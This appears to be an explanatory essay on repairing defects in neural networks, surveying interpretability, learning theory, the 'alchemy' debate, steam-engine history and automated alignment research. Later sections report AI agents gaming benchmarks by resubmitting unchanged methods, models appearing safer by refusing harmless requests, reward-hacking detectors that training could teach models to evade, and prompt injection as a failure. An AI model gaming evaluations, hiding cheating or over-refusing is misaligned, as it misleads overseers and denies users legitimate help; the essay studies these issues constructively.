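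Some documented repairs began with a look inside the network, but mostly in favourable conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the small clinical networks by reading their weights, but it also had the rules that gave the right answers. GPT-6 Astra stopped a small language model from looping by editing neurons connected with the problem. Syed's edits elsewhere also stopped the loops, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the interpretation of the network behind it was right.

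For large models, developers have found it easier to turn an internal finding into a detector than into a repair. One example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it while the model runs. A company could use such a probe to stop an agent before it does damage, but the probe doesn't change the weights, so the model will still try to cheat. Penalising the signal during training might remove the habit, but it might also teach the model to cheat without producing the signal, and the developer would then lose the detector as well.

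## What does the theory of deep learning explain?

Interpretability researchers usually study one trained network at a time, while theorists look for results that hold for many networks, such as how the error depends on a network's size, its data or its learning rate. Their oldest question about deep learning is how a network generalises, meaning how it behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. With an answer, the developer of the bicycle classifier might understand why her network handles most new photographs correctly, and perhaps know where to expect it to fail.

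### The classical limit on errors

A classifier's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong, and its true error is the chance that it gets a new example wrong. In statistical learning theory, the classical approach, researchers try to prove an upper limit, or bound, on the gap between the two. The theory assumes that the training examples and the new ones come independently from the same source, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains.

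The simplest bound takes three steps:

1. For one classifier that someone picks before seeing the n training examples, the chance that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²).
2. If training can choose among M classifiers, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most M times as large.
3. Setting this chance to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

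true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The more classifiers there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one fits the training data by luck. Consider a network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, trained on 50,000 pictures. The number of possible classifiers is then 2 to the power of about 53 million. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound allows the true error to exceed the training error by up to 1,913 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out.

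More refined bounds replace M with a measure of capacity, meaning how flexibly the available classifiers can fit any set of labels. For networks, capacity also grows with the number of weights. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a blog post on the field's history, says that by such measures even a network with 100,000 weights should be useless on new data. Yet in the mid-2010s, networks with tens of millions of weights were beating every other method at classifying photographs. Theorists still hoped to find a measure of capacity that was low for these networks.

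### Networks that fit random labels

That hope suffered badly from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, whose small pictures fall into ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained several standard networks without changing any settings. These are the results without any technique for discouraging memorisation:

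| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels have nothing to do with the pictures, so the networks could only memorise them, and on new pictures they did no better than guessing. Memorising took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on the true labels. A larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels on ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 networks could also fit pictures made of pure noise.

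The small Inception network's gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. Its structure, size and training procedure were the same both times, so a bound on the gap that depends only on these must allow for 90 points in both cases, which makes it useless for the true labels. Bounds based on the usual measures of capacity fail for this reason, as do bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much a training procedure's result can depend on a single example.

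Techniques against memorisation do not fully explain why networks perform well on new data. The Inception network reached a test accuracy of 85.75 per cent without weight decay or random cropping, and 89.05 per cent with both. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 weights.

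A developer cannot tell from perfect accuracy on the training photographs whether a network has learned to recognise bicycles, memorised the photographs, or done some of each. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, but their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

### More weights, fewer errors

In double descent, a model's error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again as weights are added. Classical statistics predicts the first fall, and the rise once the model starts to fit noise, but not the second fall. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak in error where a model can just barely fit its training set.

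A model with three weights is enough to show this. Suppose the correct output is always the first number in the input. The training examples are (1, 1), labeled 1, and (1, 1.1), labeled 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. For the new input (1, 3), the model should return 1.

- With a weight for the first number only, the best fit is 1.1, and the model returns 1.1.
- With a weight for each number, only the weights (−1, 2) fit both examples, and the model returns 5.
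- Now add a third, irrelevant number, which is 0.5 in the first example, −0.5 in the second and 0 in the new input. Infinitely many sets of weights fit. The smallest is about (0.52, 0.56, −0.14), and the model returns 2.2.

With two weights, the model has to fit the faulty label exactly, and the only way to do so requires large weights. With a third weight, other exact fits are possible. For linear models like this one, gradient descent starting from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, so adding the useless third number improves the result.

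The same two-weight model shows how more data can hurt. If it is trained on only the first example, the smallest weights that fit are (0.5, 0.5) and it returns 2. Adding the second example changes the answer from 2 to 5. A developer who adds photographs of bicycles at dusk and retrains could in principle reach this peak.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size, perhaps because common practices such as early stopping suppress it. The discovery of double descent corrected a mistaken belief about large models, but the phenomenon has little to do with most failures that developers see.

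### Bounds based on compression

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that none of this required a new theory. Wilson traces double descent back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with linear models. He also reproduces the mixture of learning and memorising with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method. In his account, a model that can represent almost anything can still generalise well, as long as it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit. One of his examples is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power, trained with a larger penalty on higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve and uses the high powers only when the data require them.

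An old type of bound makes this precise. The classical bound divides the permitted chance of error, δ, equally among all M classifiers, while this one allows unequal shares. If a classifier that takes b bits to describe in some agreed code gets a share of 2^−b, then ln M in the formula becomes 0.69b. The bound then depends on the length of the trained network's description, not on its number of weights.

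Suppose the network trained on 50,000 pictures can be compressed to 10,000 bits. Its true error is then at most 26 percentage points above its training error, instead of 1,913. The bound also correctly gives no guarantee for a network that has only memorised random labels. Describing 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and so does describing a network that reproduces them all. The permitted gap is then 107 points, which is more than the largest possible gap of 100.

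Real bounds of this type can be informative. Wilson cites a 16.6 per cent limit on the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights, which holds with at least 95 per cent probability. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues extended the method to pretrained language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), but the compression this required was so severe that the models wrote poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted individual tokens instead of whole documents as the data. This made n much larger, so they could use lighter compression and obtain bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

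*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds for language models with billions of weights. It describes a model through its training instead of its weights. A "student" model generates random pieces of text, a "teacher" trained on real data picks one, and the student trains on it. The untrained student, the random seed and the list of picks are enough to rebuild the trained student exactly, so the list is a complete description of it. Each pick takes few bits to record when the student and teacher already make similar predictions. For models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, the description takes about one bit per weight, while the best earlier methods needed up to four. Larger models are more compressible relative to their data, so the bound gets tighter as models grow.

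Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explaining generalisation by the simplicity of an individual network. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of models, and no theorem shows that a single network generalises because its weights are small or its description is short. Compression bounds seem to survive this objection, but only because they also concern a class. Few networks have short descriptions, so one that does is unlikely to fit the data by luck. These bounds don't explain why gradient descent finds networks with short descriptions, or why such networks can predict photographs and text.

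The bounds also offer little help with repair. A network with an error of at most 16.6 per cent can still misclassify every bicycle at dusk, if such pictures are rare. If the developer's customers start driving in winter, when more driving happens at dusk, the new photographs no longer come from the same source as the training data, so the bound doesn't apply.

### What networks learn first

Many theorists have turned from bounds to predicting what training does. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) groups this work into five strands: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits in which networks become infinitely large, simple laws found by experiment, theories of training settings, and behaviour that different networks share. The paper proposes calling this work "learning mechanics" because, like mechanics in physics,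 it describes how a system moves, in this case through the space of possible weights.

The best-known solvable case is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no function such as ReLU between them. Its smallest version has one input and two weights, a and b, and multiplies the input by ab. Suppose that the right multiplier is s and the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps moves a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If a and b start equal, their product u grows at the rate

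2u(s − u)

At first u is tiny, so it grows slowly, but it grows faster when s is larger. For example, if two such networks start from u = 0.001, one learning a strong pattern (s = 3) and the other a weak one (s = 1), then after two units of time the first has learned 98 per cent of its pattern and the second 5 per cent.

Larger deep linear networks also learn the strongest relationships between input and output first. Ordinary networks often behave similarly, learning simple functions before complicated ones. This plausibly explains some defects. If few training photographs show bicycles at dusk, the relationship between those pictures and the label "bicycle" is weak, and training may stop before the network has learned it. But the exact calculation requires a linear network with carefully chosen starting weights. Solvable models with nonlinear functions such as ReLU each cover only part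 of what real networks do, and Simon and colleagues say no general framework has emerged.

### Very wide networks

A network's width is the number of neurons in a layer. As the width grows towards infinity, training can become simple enough to solve even with ReLU neurons. Suppose that a network adds up the outputs of N neurons and divides by √N. Each weight then affects the output by roughly 1/√N. If every weight moves by 1/√N in the right direction, the total effect is N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. With 10,000 neurons, a change of about 0.01 in each weight is enough to change the output by 1. The weights hardly move, so the slopes of the output with respect to the weights hardly change either, and a straight-line formula describes the whole of training:

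f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (slopes at θ₀ for x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights. The network trains like a linear model whose features are these fixed slopes. To find out how training on one input, z, affects the output for another, x, theorists multiply the two inputs' lists of slopes entry by entry and add up the products. The sum, K(x, z), is the neural tangent kernel.

The kernel lets a developer predict a repair's side effects, which is what developers need from a theory of repair. In the earlier two-weight classifier, correcting the point C = (1, 1.5) broke the answer for D = (1, 1.6). That classifier is linear, so its slopes are the inputs, and K(C, C) = 3.25 while K(C, D) = 3.4. The developer could therefore have calculated beforehand that raising C's score by 0.6 would raise D's by 0.6 × 3.4/3.25 = 0.63, from −0.6 to 0.03.

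Real networks mostly don't stay in this regime, which theorists call "lazy". In the infinite limit, the hidden layers respond to every input as they did before training, so the network learns no new features and can only reweight the random ones it started with. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a later post by the same blogger, notes that ordinary networks have outperformed their own tangent kernels.

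Theorists found a second limit, in which the network still learns features, by dividing the sum by N instead of √N. Each weight then affects the output by only 1/N, so the weights must each move by about 1 to change the output by 1. Simon and colleagues show both regimes in one network of 200 neurons, trained to imitate a network of three. With a small multiplier on the network's output, its weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three neurons. With a large multiplier, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved.

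This "rich" limit describes real networks better but is harder to solve, so developers can no longer easily predict side effects. Fine-tuning may be an exception, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the linear regime during it. If so, a developer could estimate how a fine-tuning step would change any other answer, but she could not list every answer she would want to check.

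### Scaling laws

The loss of a large network on new data falls predictably as developers add weights, data or computation. When the other two are plentiful, the relationship is roughly a power law. For the number of weights, N, it is

loss = (N₀/N)^α

where experiments supply the constants N₀ and α. With an exponent α of 0.076, multiplying the weights by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076 = 0.84, a cut of about 16 per cent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. Developers fit such a curve to small models and use it to decide how large the next model should be and how much data it needs.

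The laws are accurate, but nobody can yet explain why the curve is a power law or calculate the exponent in advance for a realistic model. Proposed explanations rely on the structure of the data, for instance that the patterns left to learn become rarer and rarer, but the exponent may also depend on the network's design and the training method. Simon and colleagues consider predicting these exponents a decisive test for any theory, and report only early progress.

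### The edge of stability

A second experimental law concerns the shape of the loss during training, and theorists can derive much of it. Start with a single weight, w, and the loss ½λw². The slope is λw, where λ is the curvature, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new w = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, this threshold is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so it crosses the minimum but gets closer, but at 210 each step multiplies it by −1.1, so it gets further away.

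A network's sharpness is the largest curvature of its loss in any direction. In experiments that compute every step from the whole training set, the sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. The loss fluctuates but keeps falling in the long run, although one might expect training to diverge unless the sharpness stayed below 2/η. Researchers call this behavior the edge of stability.

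An example with only two weights shows why training doesn't diverge. If the loss is ½vw², the second weight, v, is the curvature in the direction of w. When v is above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, w oscillates more and more widely. But each step also lowers v by ½ηw², because the slope of the loss with respect to v is ½w². The curvature therefore falls faster as the oscillations grow, until it drops below 2/η and w settles down. In real networks, oscillations similarly push the weights towards flatter regions, and theorists can now predict the path of the weights quite closely.

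Researchers can't yet explain why the sharpness of realistic networks rises in the first place. They also lack an equally complete account of training on small random batches with adaptive step sizes, which is how developers train language models. Even so, the result can prevent a wrong diagnosis. Without it, a developer who sees the loss fluctuate and measures a sharpness of 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 might conclude that the learning rate is a bug, when this behaviour is normal.

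### Settings that carry over to larger models

The learning rate, η, is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training. A good value for a small network is often bad for a large one. If a neuron has N inputs of size 1, and each training step moves every weight by about η in the direction that helps, the weighted sum of its inputs changes by about Nη per step. Adam, a common training method for language models, behaves roughly this way. If η is 0.001, the sum changes by about 1 per step for a neuron with 1,000 inputs and by about 10 for one with 10,000, which may be far too much.

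The remedy is to divide the learning rate for these weights by the width. Maximal update parameterisation, or µP, gives the power of the width by which to scale the starting weights and learning rate in each kind of layer. The mathematics behind it shows that a very wide network that neither blows up nor stops learning must end up in either the lazy or the rich regime, and µP puts it in the rich one, where it learns features.

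Developers can then tune the settings on a small, cheap model and use them on a large one. In one experiment with language models of different widths, the best learning rate fell as width grew under the usual scheme but stayed almost constant under µP. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* describes this as perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory and says some people would call it the only one.

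The theory itself covers only infinitely wide networks, and researchers only partly understand why the settings stabilise at the much smaller widths used in practice. Other rules relate the learning rate to the batch size. For plain gradient descent on random batches, doubling both while halving the number of steps leaves training almost unchanged. For adaptive methods such as Adam, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

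These rules prevent some failures. A badly chosen learning rate is a fault in the training program, and µP makes it less likely in a model that is too expensive to train twice. But good settings don't prevent defects that come from unrepresentative data, such as the one in the bicycle classifier.

### What different networks have in common

The fifth strand covers behaviour that recurs across networks with different designs, data or random starting weights. For example, researchers trained several designs of diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step, on the same data. Given the same noise, the models produced nearly identical pictures. The internal activations of different networks, even a language model and a vision model, also tend to become more alike as the networks get larger and better, though how alike they appear depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

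The behaviour that networks share could include failures. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies often failed on the same variant of a question. If similar data lead different networks to similar solutions, a defect may come more from the data than from any one network's weights, in which case retraining with a different design would not remove it. This is a guess, and Simon and colleagues stress that nobody knows how widely the similarity extends or which networks it covers.

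Theory has come closest to predicting specific behaviour in diffusion models. Recent work, including a 2025 paper by Kamb and Ganguli, starts from simple assumptions, such as that the network builds each part of a picture mainly from the parts near it. According to Simon and colleagues, such assumptions yield accurate numerical predictions of the models' behaviour. These predictions go well beyond an average loss, so theory is not restricted to averages in principle.

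### Equal averages, different failures

Most of the other results do concern averages, and a developer can't recover a single failure from an average. Consider two language models, each with the usual loss of −ln p, and four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

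The first four numeric columns give p, the probability each model assigns to the right answer. Models A and B have the same average loss, 0.65, but model A fails question 4 and model B fails question 1. A scaling law that predicted this loss would be correct for both models but would not help anyone find either failure.

The same thing happens with real networks. When You and colleagues tested FSGMix on ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed, but many photographs went from being classified correctly to incorrectly, or the reverse. A theory that perfectly predicted accuracy before and after the repair would have left out nearly everything the repair did.

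Rare defects barely change the average loss. Suppose a defect affects one input in 10,000 and lowers the probability of the right answer there from 0.9 to 0.1. The average loss rises by about 0.0002. If the loss is around 2, that is a change of about 0.01%, which a developer could hardly distinguish from the ordinary variation between two training runs.

Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They want a theory that leaves out detail in favour of insight, and expect it to be too low-level to deal with meaning on its own. They leave meaning to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, with learning mechanics as the physics. Theory could still support repair indirectly by testing the assumptions of interpretability research, such as the assumption that a network keeps a given feature or computation in a particular place. ROME relies on this assumption, and Hase and colleagues'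 results cast doubt on it. If a theory showed when it holds, developers would know when a small edit has a chance of working, but no such theory exists yet.

### The missing theory of data

Critics of deep learning theory argue that it studies the wrong object and that it most needs a theory of data. The random-label experiment is good evidence for this view. The network and training procedure stayed the same, and replacing the true labels with random ones was enough to make the resulting classifier useless. Any explanation of why networks generalise must therefore refer to the data, just as any explanation of why a network fails on bicycles at dusk must refer to what the training photographs showed.

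Theorists know some broad facts about natural data. Word frequencies follow a power law, many kinds of image and sound have similar statistics at different scales, and pictures and sentences are built from parts within parts. But many of the models that theorists can solve use inputs drawn from a bell curve instead of natural data. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems and ask which few statistics of a dataset determine what a network learns from it.

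For a deep linear network, theorists know the relevant statistics and can calculate from them which patterns the network will learn and when. To do the same for the bicycle classifier, someone would have to express "a bicycle at dusk" as a property of pixels, which amounts to writing part of the missing specification.

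## Can defects be repaired without a theory?

A developer may not need to know how a network learned a defect if she can try many changes, measure the results and keep what works. Engineers have improved many machines this way.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said in an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that they barely understood.

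Yann LeCun of Facebook called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argues that useful devices have "almost always preceded" the theory that explains them, and lists the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane and the computer. He adds that researchers neglected neural networks for more than ten years because they had no proof that training would converge, although there was ample evidence that the networks worked.

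Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than it seemed. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi accepts that alchemical methods "fix immediate problems" and says that mathematics for its own sake won't help. He asks for simple experiments and simple theorems that researchers can learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht ask for controlled experiments and call "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

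The addendum also corrects an example from the talk, in which training broke down after a change in how a program rounded numbers. Rahimi had presented this as a sign of how fragile gradient descent is. A colleague then found that the program had rounded a setting of Adam, a training method, from 0.999 to 1, which caused divisions by zero. The colleague needed no theory of deep learning to find this ordinary bug.

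### What steam engineers learned by trial

The history of the steam engine supports LeCun's view that invention comes before theory. Thomas Newcomen built practical engines about fifty years before James Watt, and the science of heat took its modern form only around 1850. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes how engineers in Cornwall kept improving Watt's design before then, and how George Corliss combined earlier ideas about valves into a better engine in 1849. The Cornish engineers could measure their progress by an engine's duty, which was the weight of water it could lift by one foot for each bushel of coal.

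But the lack of a theory also misled engineers. Arthur Woolf built an engine that used the same steam twice, first in a small cylinder and then in a larger one. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to 20 times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the atmosphere. This was a large overestimate, so he made the first cylinder far too small. When the engine failed, he searched the pistons for a nonexistent leak instead of questioning the rule. He got the design to work after years of trial and error, but other engineers' small improvements then overtook it.

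Without a theory, people may also neglect a repair that is already known. In 1769 Watt recommended keeping a steam engine's cylinder as hot as the steam entering it, but for decades builders insulated cylinders or not as they pleased. Many thought of steam as something that pushed, like water on a wheel, which gave them no obvious reason to keep the cylinder as hot as possible.

Sadi Carnot supplied the reason in 1824. An engine does work as heat passes from something hot to something cold, so any heat that escapes on the way is wasted. In 1854 Macquorn Rankine gave engineers a simple rule, with temperatures counted from absolute zero:

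unavoidable loss / heat received = temperature at which heat leaves / temperature at which heat enters

Work on a steam engine's valves could not have revealed the minimum share of heat that the engine must lose. If steam enters at 100 °C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and leaves at 40 °C (313), the engine must lose at least 313/373 of the heat, or 84 per cent. If the steam enters at 190 °C, the minimum loss is 68 per cent, so the largest share of the heat that the engine could turn into work doubles from 16 to 32 per cent.

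John Elder, who probably had Rankine's advice, then put a two-cylinder engine into a ship, which burned 25 per cent less coal than a comparable ship. By about 1890 the best marine engines used 1.5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, compared with about five for a typical ocean steamship a few decades earlier. Theory was only partly responsible for this improvement, since the two-cylinder engine dated from the 1780s and higher pressures also needed the approval of safety officials. Engineers mainly used theory to decide which of their existing ideas were worth pursuing.

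The comparison has limits. A critic quoted by VentureBeat objects that earlier engineering of this kind was built on natural science, and Newcomen did rely on discoveries about atmospheric pressure. For repair, it matters more that Woolf could inspect his pistons. Thermodynamics explained how much coal an engine should burn on average, but an engineer could find a leak by looking. The developer of the bicycle classifier has neither a comparable theory nor a part she can inspect for damage.

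### AI agents as repair engineers

The best recent evidence for repair by trial comes from AI agents that run the trials themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, worked with Anthropic on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models. These included sycophancy, deception, revealing private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). The models to repair were small, with about 2 to 7 billion weights. For each behaviour, the process was as follows:

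1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each receive a definition of the failure, the names of three to five benchmarks and the model's current scores. They don't see the test questions.
3. Each agent proposes a training method and its data, and describes both in a short paper before seeing any result.
4. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a second check compares the code with the paper.
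5. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
6. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it. Each agent then starts again, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

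One hallucination benchmark started at 0.577, so raising it to about 0.79 would close half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents calculated the share of the gap closed on each benchmark and tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Uneven results lower this mean. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If a method fails to improve even one benchmark, its score is zero.

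According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent of the gap. All ten also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had no information about. The improvement remained when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, they closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20 per cent, but Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20 per cent ahead of the best human proposal.

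The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues say. The researchers had to submit a method without testing it, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. The result shows that about 150 trials can beat one careful guess, which is roughly what one would expect from LeCun's argument, but it is little evidence on whether agents have better ideas than people.

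The trials also drew on some understanding of how models work. In the main sycophancy run, 74 per cent of the methods used steering, a technique that came from studying models' activations. The winning method steered the model away from flattery, then trained it on the predictions it made in that state. When Chen and colleagues allowed only ordinary fine-tuning, with any data the agents could construct, the best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. Training towards the predictions of a frozen copy of the model raised this to 18.7 per cent, and lifting all the restrictions raised it to 26.4 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, but together they suggest that partial knowledge of a model's internals can make trial and error more productive.

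### When the benchmark improves more than the model

Agents can raise a benchmark score without much improving the behaviour that the benchmark is meant to measure. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues scored the agents on a single prompt injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0 per cent on a second. On a third, the figure was −11.9 per cent, meaning that the model got worse. The main experiments therefore used several benchmarks for each failure.

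Even then, the winning methods had mixed results in a more open-ended audit. In the audit, one model invents situations that might provoke the failure, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The winning method against prompt injection lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86 per cent of the way to 1. The winner against deception lowered it from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28 per cent of the way, although it had closed 82 per cent of the gap on its benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did just as well in the audit, so the later gains may have been specific to the benchmarks.

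The side effects were larger than the phrase "largely preserving capability" suggests. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The method against reward hacking also lowered scores on school mathematics by 10 points. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if a loss was statistically clear. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that usually required a drop of more than 11 to 13 points. They write that the check "rules out a collapse" but does not show that capability is unchanged.

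A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion weights, the agents worked on ten kinds of failure at once. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on the joint measure, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed the check for such refusals scored 22.

Some agents also cheated. A monitor found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating could manipulate the evaluation.

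Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that automated research on tasks people can't easily check will contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Agents may make different mistakes from people, and agents with the same weights and training data may all make the same ones. Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is safer to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a method works. This is a good answer for failures that the benchmarks capture, but it doesn't help with rare or new failures that have no benchmark, which Chen and colleagues list first among the problems still to solve. Their report was originally called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

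They also tried the approach on a model close to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65 per cent of the gap on the audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72 per cent. Sonnet used only about 2,400 examples, but it had selected them using the same audit, and the early version had already had some training in good behaviour. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

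### A lower rate and a repaired failure

Suppose that a model gives false answers to 400 of 1,000 test questions, and a new training method cuts that number by 85 per cent, to 60. The method has fixed at least 340 of the original failures, but a user who complained about one particular answer may find it unchanged, and some of the 60 may be questions that the model used to answer correctly.

A developer could fine-tune the model on that one question until the answer changes. This would fix the failure but might leave the defect that caused it, so she would need to run the same further tests as after a knowledge edit, even if the model's average error fell.

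A test can't show that a failure never happens, either. The benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study average about 200 questions each. If a model passed all 200, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A developer would need about three million tests without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that failures occur less than once in a million answers.

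For many uses, developers only need to make errors less frequent. If ChatGPT mentioned goblins once in a million answers, hardly anyone would mind. A company that transcribes speech can accept some wrong words if a typist corrects them, and every reduction in errors saves the typist time. A lower error rate is also enough for other uses where a single error does little harm, someone can notice and undo it, and the test questions resemble real use.

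A lower error rate is not enough when one output can do lasting harm. A programming agent that seldom deletes a customer's files still needs a safeguard, such as a backup or a rule outside the model. A lower average error rate also does little for a person about whom a chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation. That person needs the accusation to stop, and a filter may stop it sooner than retraining.

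Averages are least useful when attackers choose the inputs. If one attempt in 20 gets past a model's refusals, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 60 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Cryptographers face the same problem, since a cipher that resists almost every attack is still broken if one attack works. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), written by a cryptography teacher, compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy too.

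Chen and colleagues propose, as future research, a program that would take a few examples of a new failure and generate a realistic test that reliably provokes it. Agents could then try to improve the score on that test. The program would have to identify which features of the examples matter, as an engineer using HUDD does.

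## Could a theoretical breakthrough change this soon?

AI agents can often improve a model's behaviour when someone has built a good test for it, but without a test they have no measure to improve. A theory might also cover outputs that nobody has tested. Existing theory mostly predicts averages, however, so developers would need a breakthrough in predicting individual outputs.

### What a theory would have to deliver

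A theory that could predict a network's behaviour from its training data would help the developer of the bicycle classifier. Before training, she could apply it to a description of her photographs and learn that the network would label most bicycles at dusk "motorbike". She could then prevent the defect by adding more pictures taken at dusk.

Once the network exists, she needs to find the cause of a failure. If it mislabels a photograph, the theory would have to let her determine whether the cause was wrong labels in the training data, too few pictures taken at dusk, or a computation that misidentifies luggage as an engine. Each cause calls for a different repair.

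She also needs a limit on side effects. If the weights are θ and the proposed change is δ, the theory should give her a small number ε such that

P(f(x; θ + δ) ≠ f(x; θ)) ≤ ε

for photographs x that the repair is not meant to affect. If ε were one in a million and customers sent in 100,000 such photographs a day, she could expect at most one changed label every ten days. She could get similar assurance by running both networks on three million photographs, but only for the sort of photographs she already has. A theory would be more useful if it also covered next winter's.

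The limit on side effects would probably be the most useful on its own. With it, she could try changes more or less blindly and keep one that fixed the problem with bicycles and altered little else. Without it, she would still have to test the consequences of any change, even if she had diagnosed the defect correctly.

Current research programmes address some of these goals more than others. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Under "useful" they list tools for designing datasets, which comes close to predicting behaviour from training data. By "humble" they mean that the theory should state where it stops applying, which a developer would want to know before relying on it for an unusual photograph. But nothing on their list concerns a single failure or the side effects of a change. *Learning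 Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, has a similar emphasis. It aims to identify the factors in training that shape generalisation, because a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the causes of a network's behaviour, although two leading teams now put less effort into complete explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to estimate from a network's weights how often the network will behave in a given way. This could in principle limit the side effects of an edit, but none of these programmes has made those side effects its main subject.

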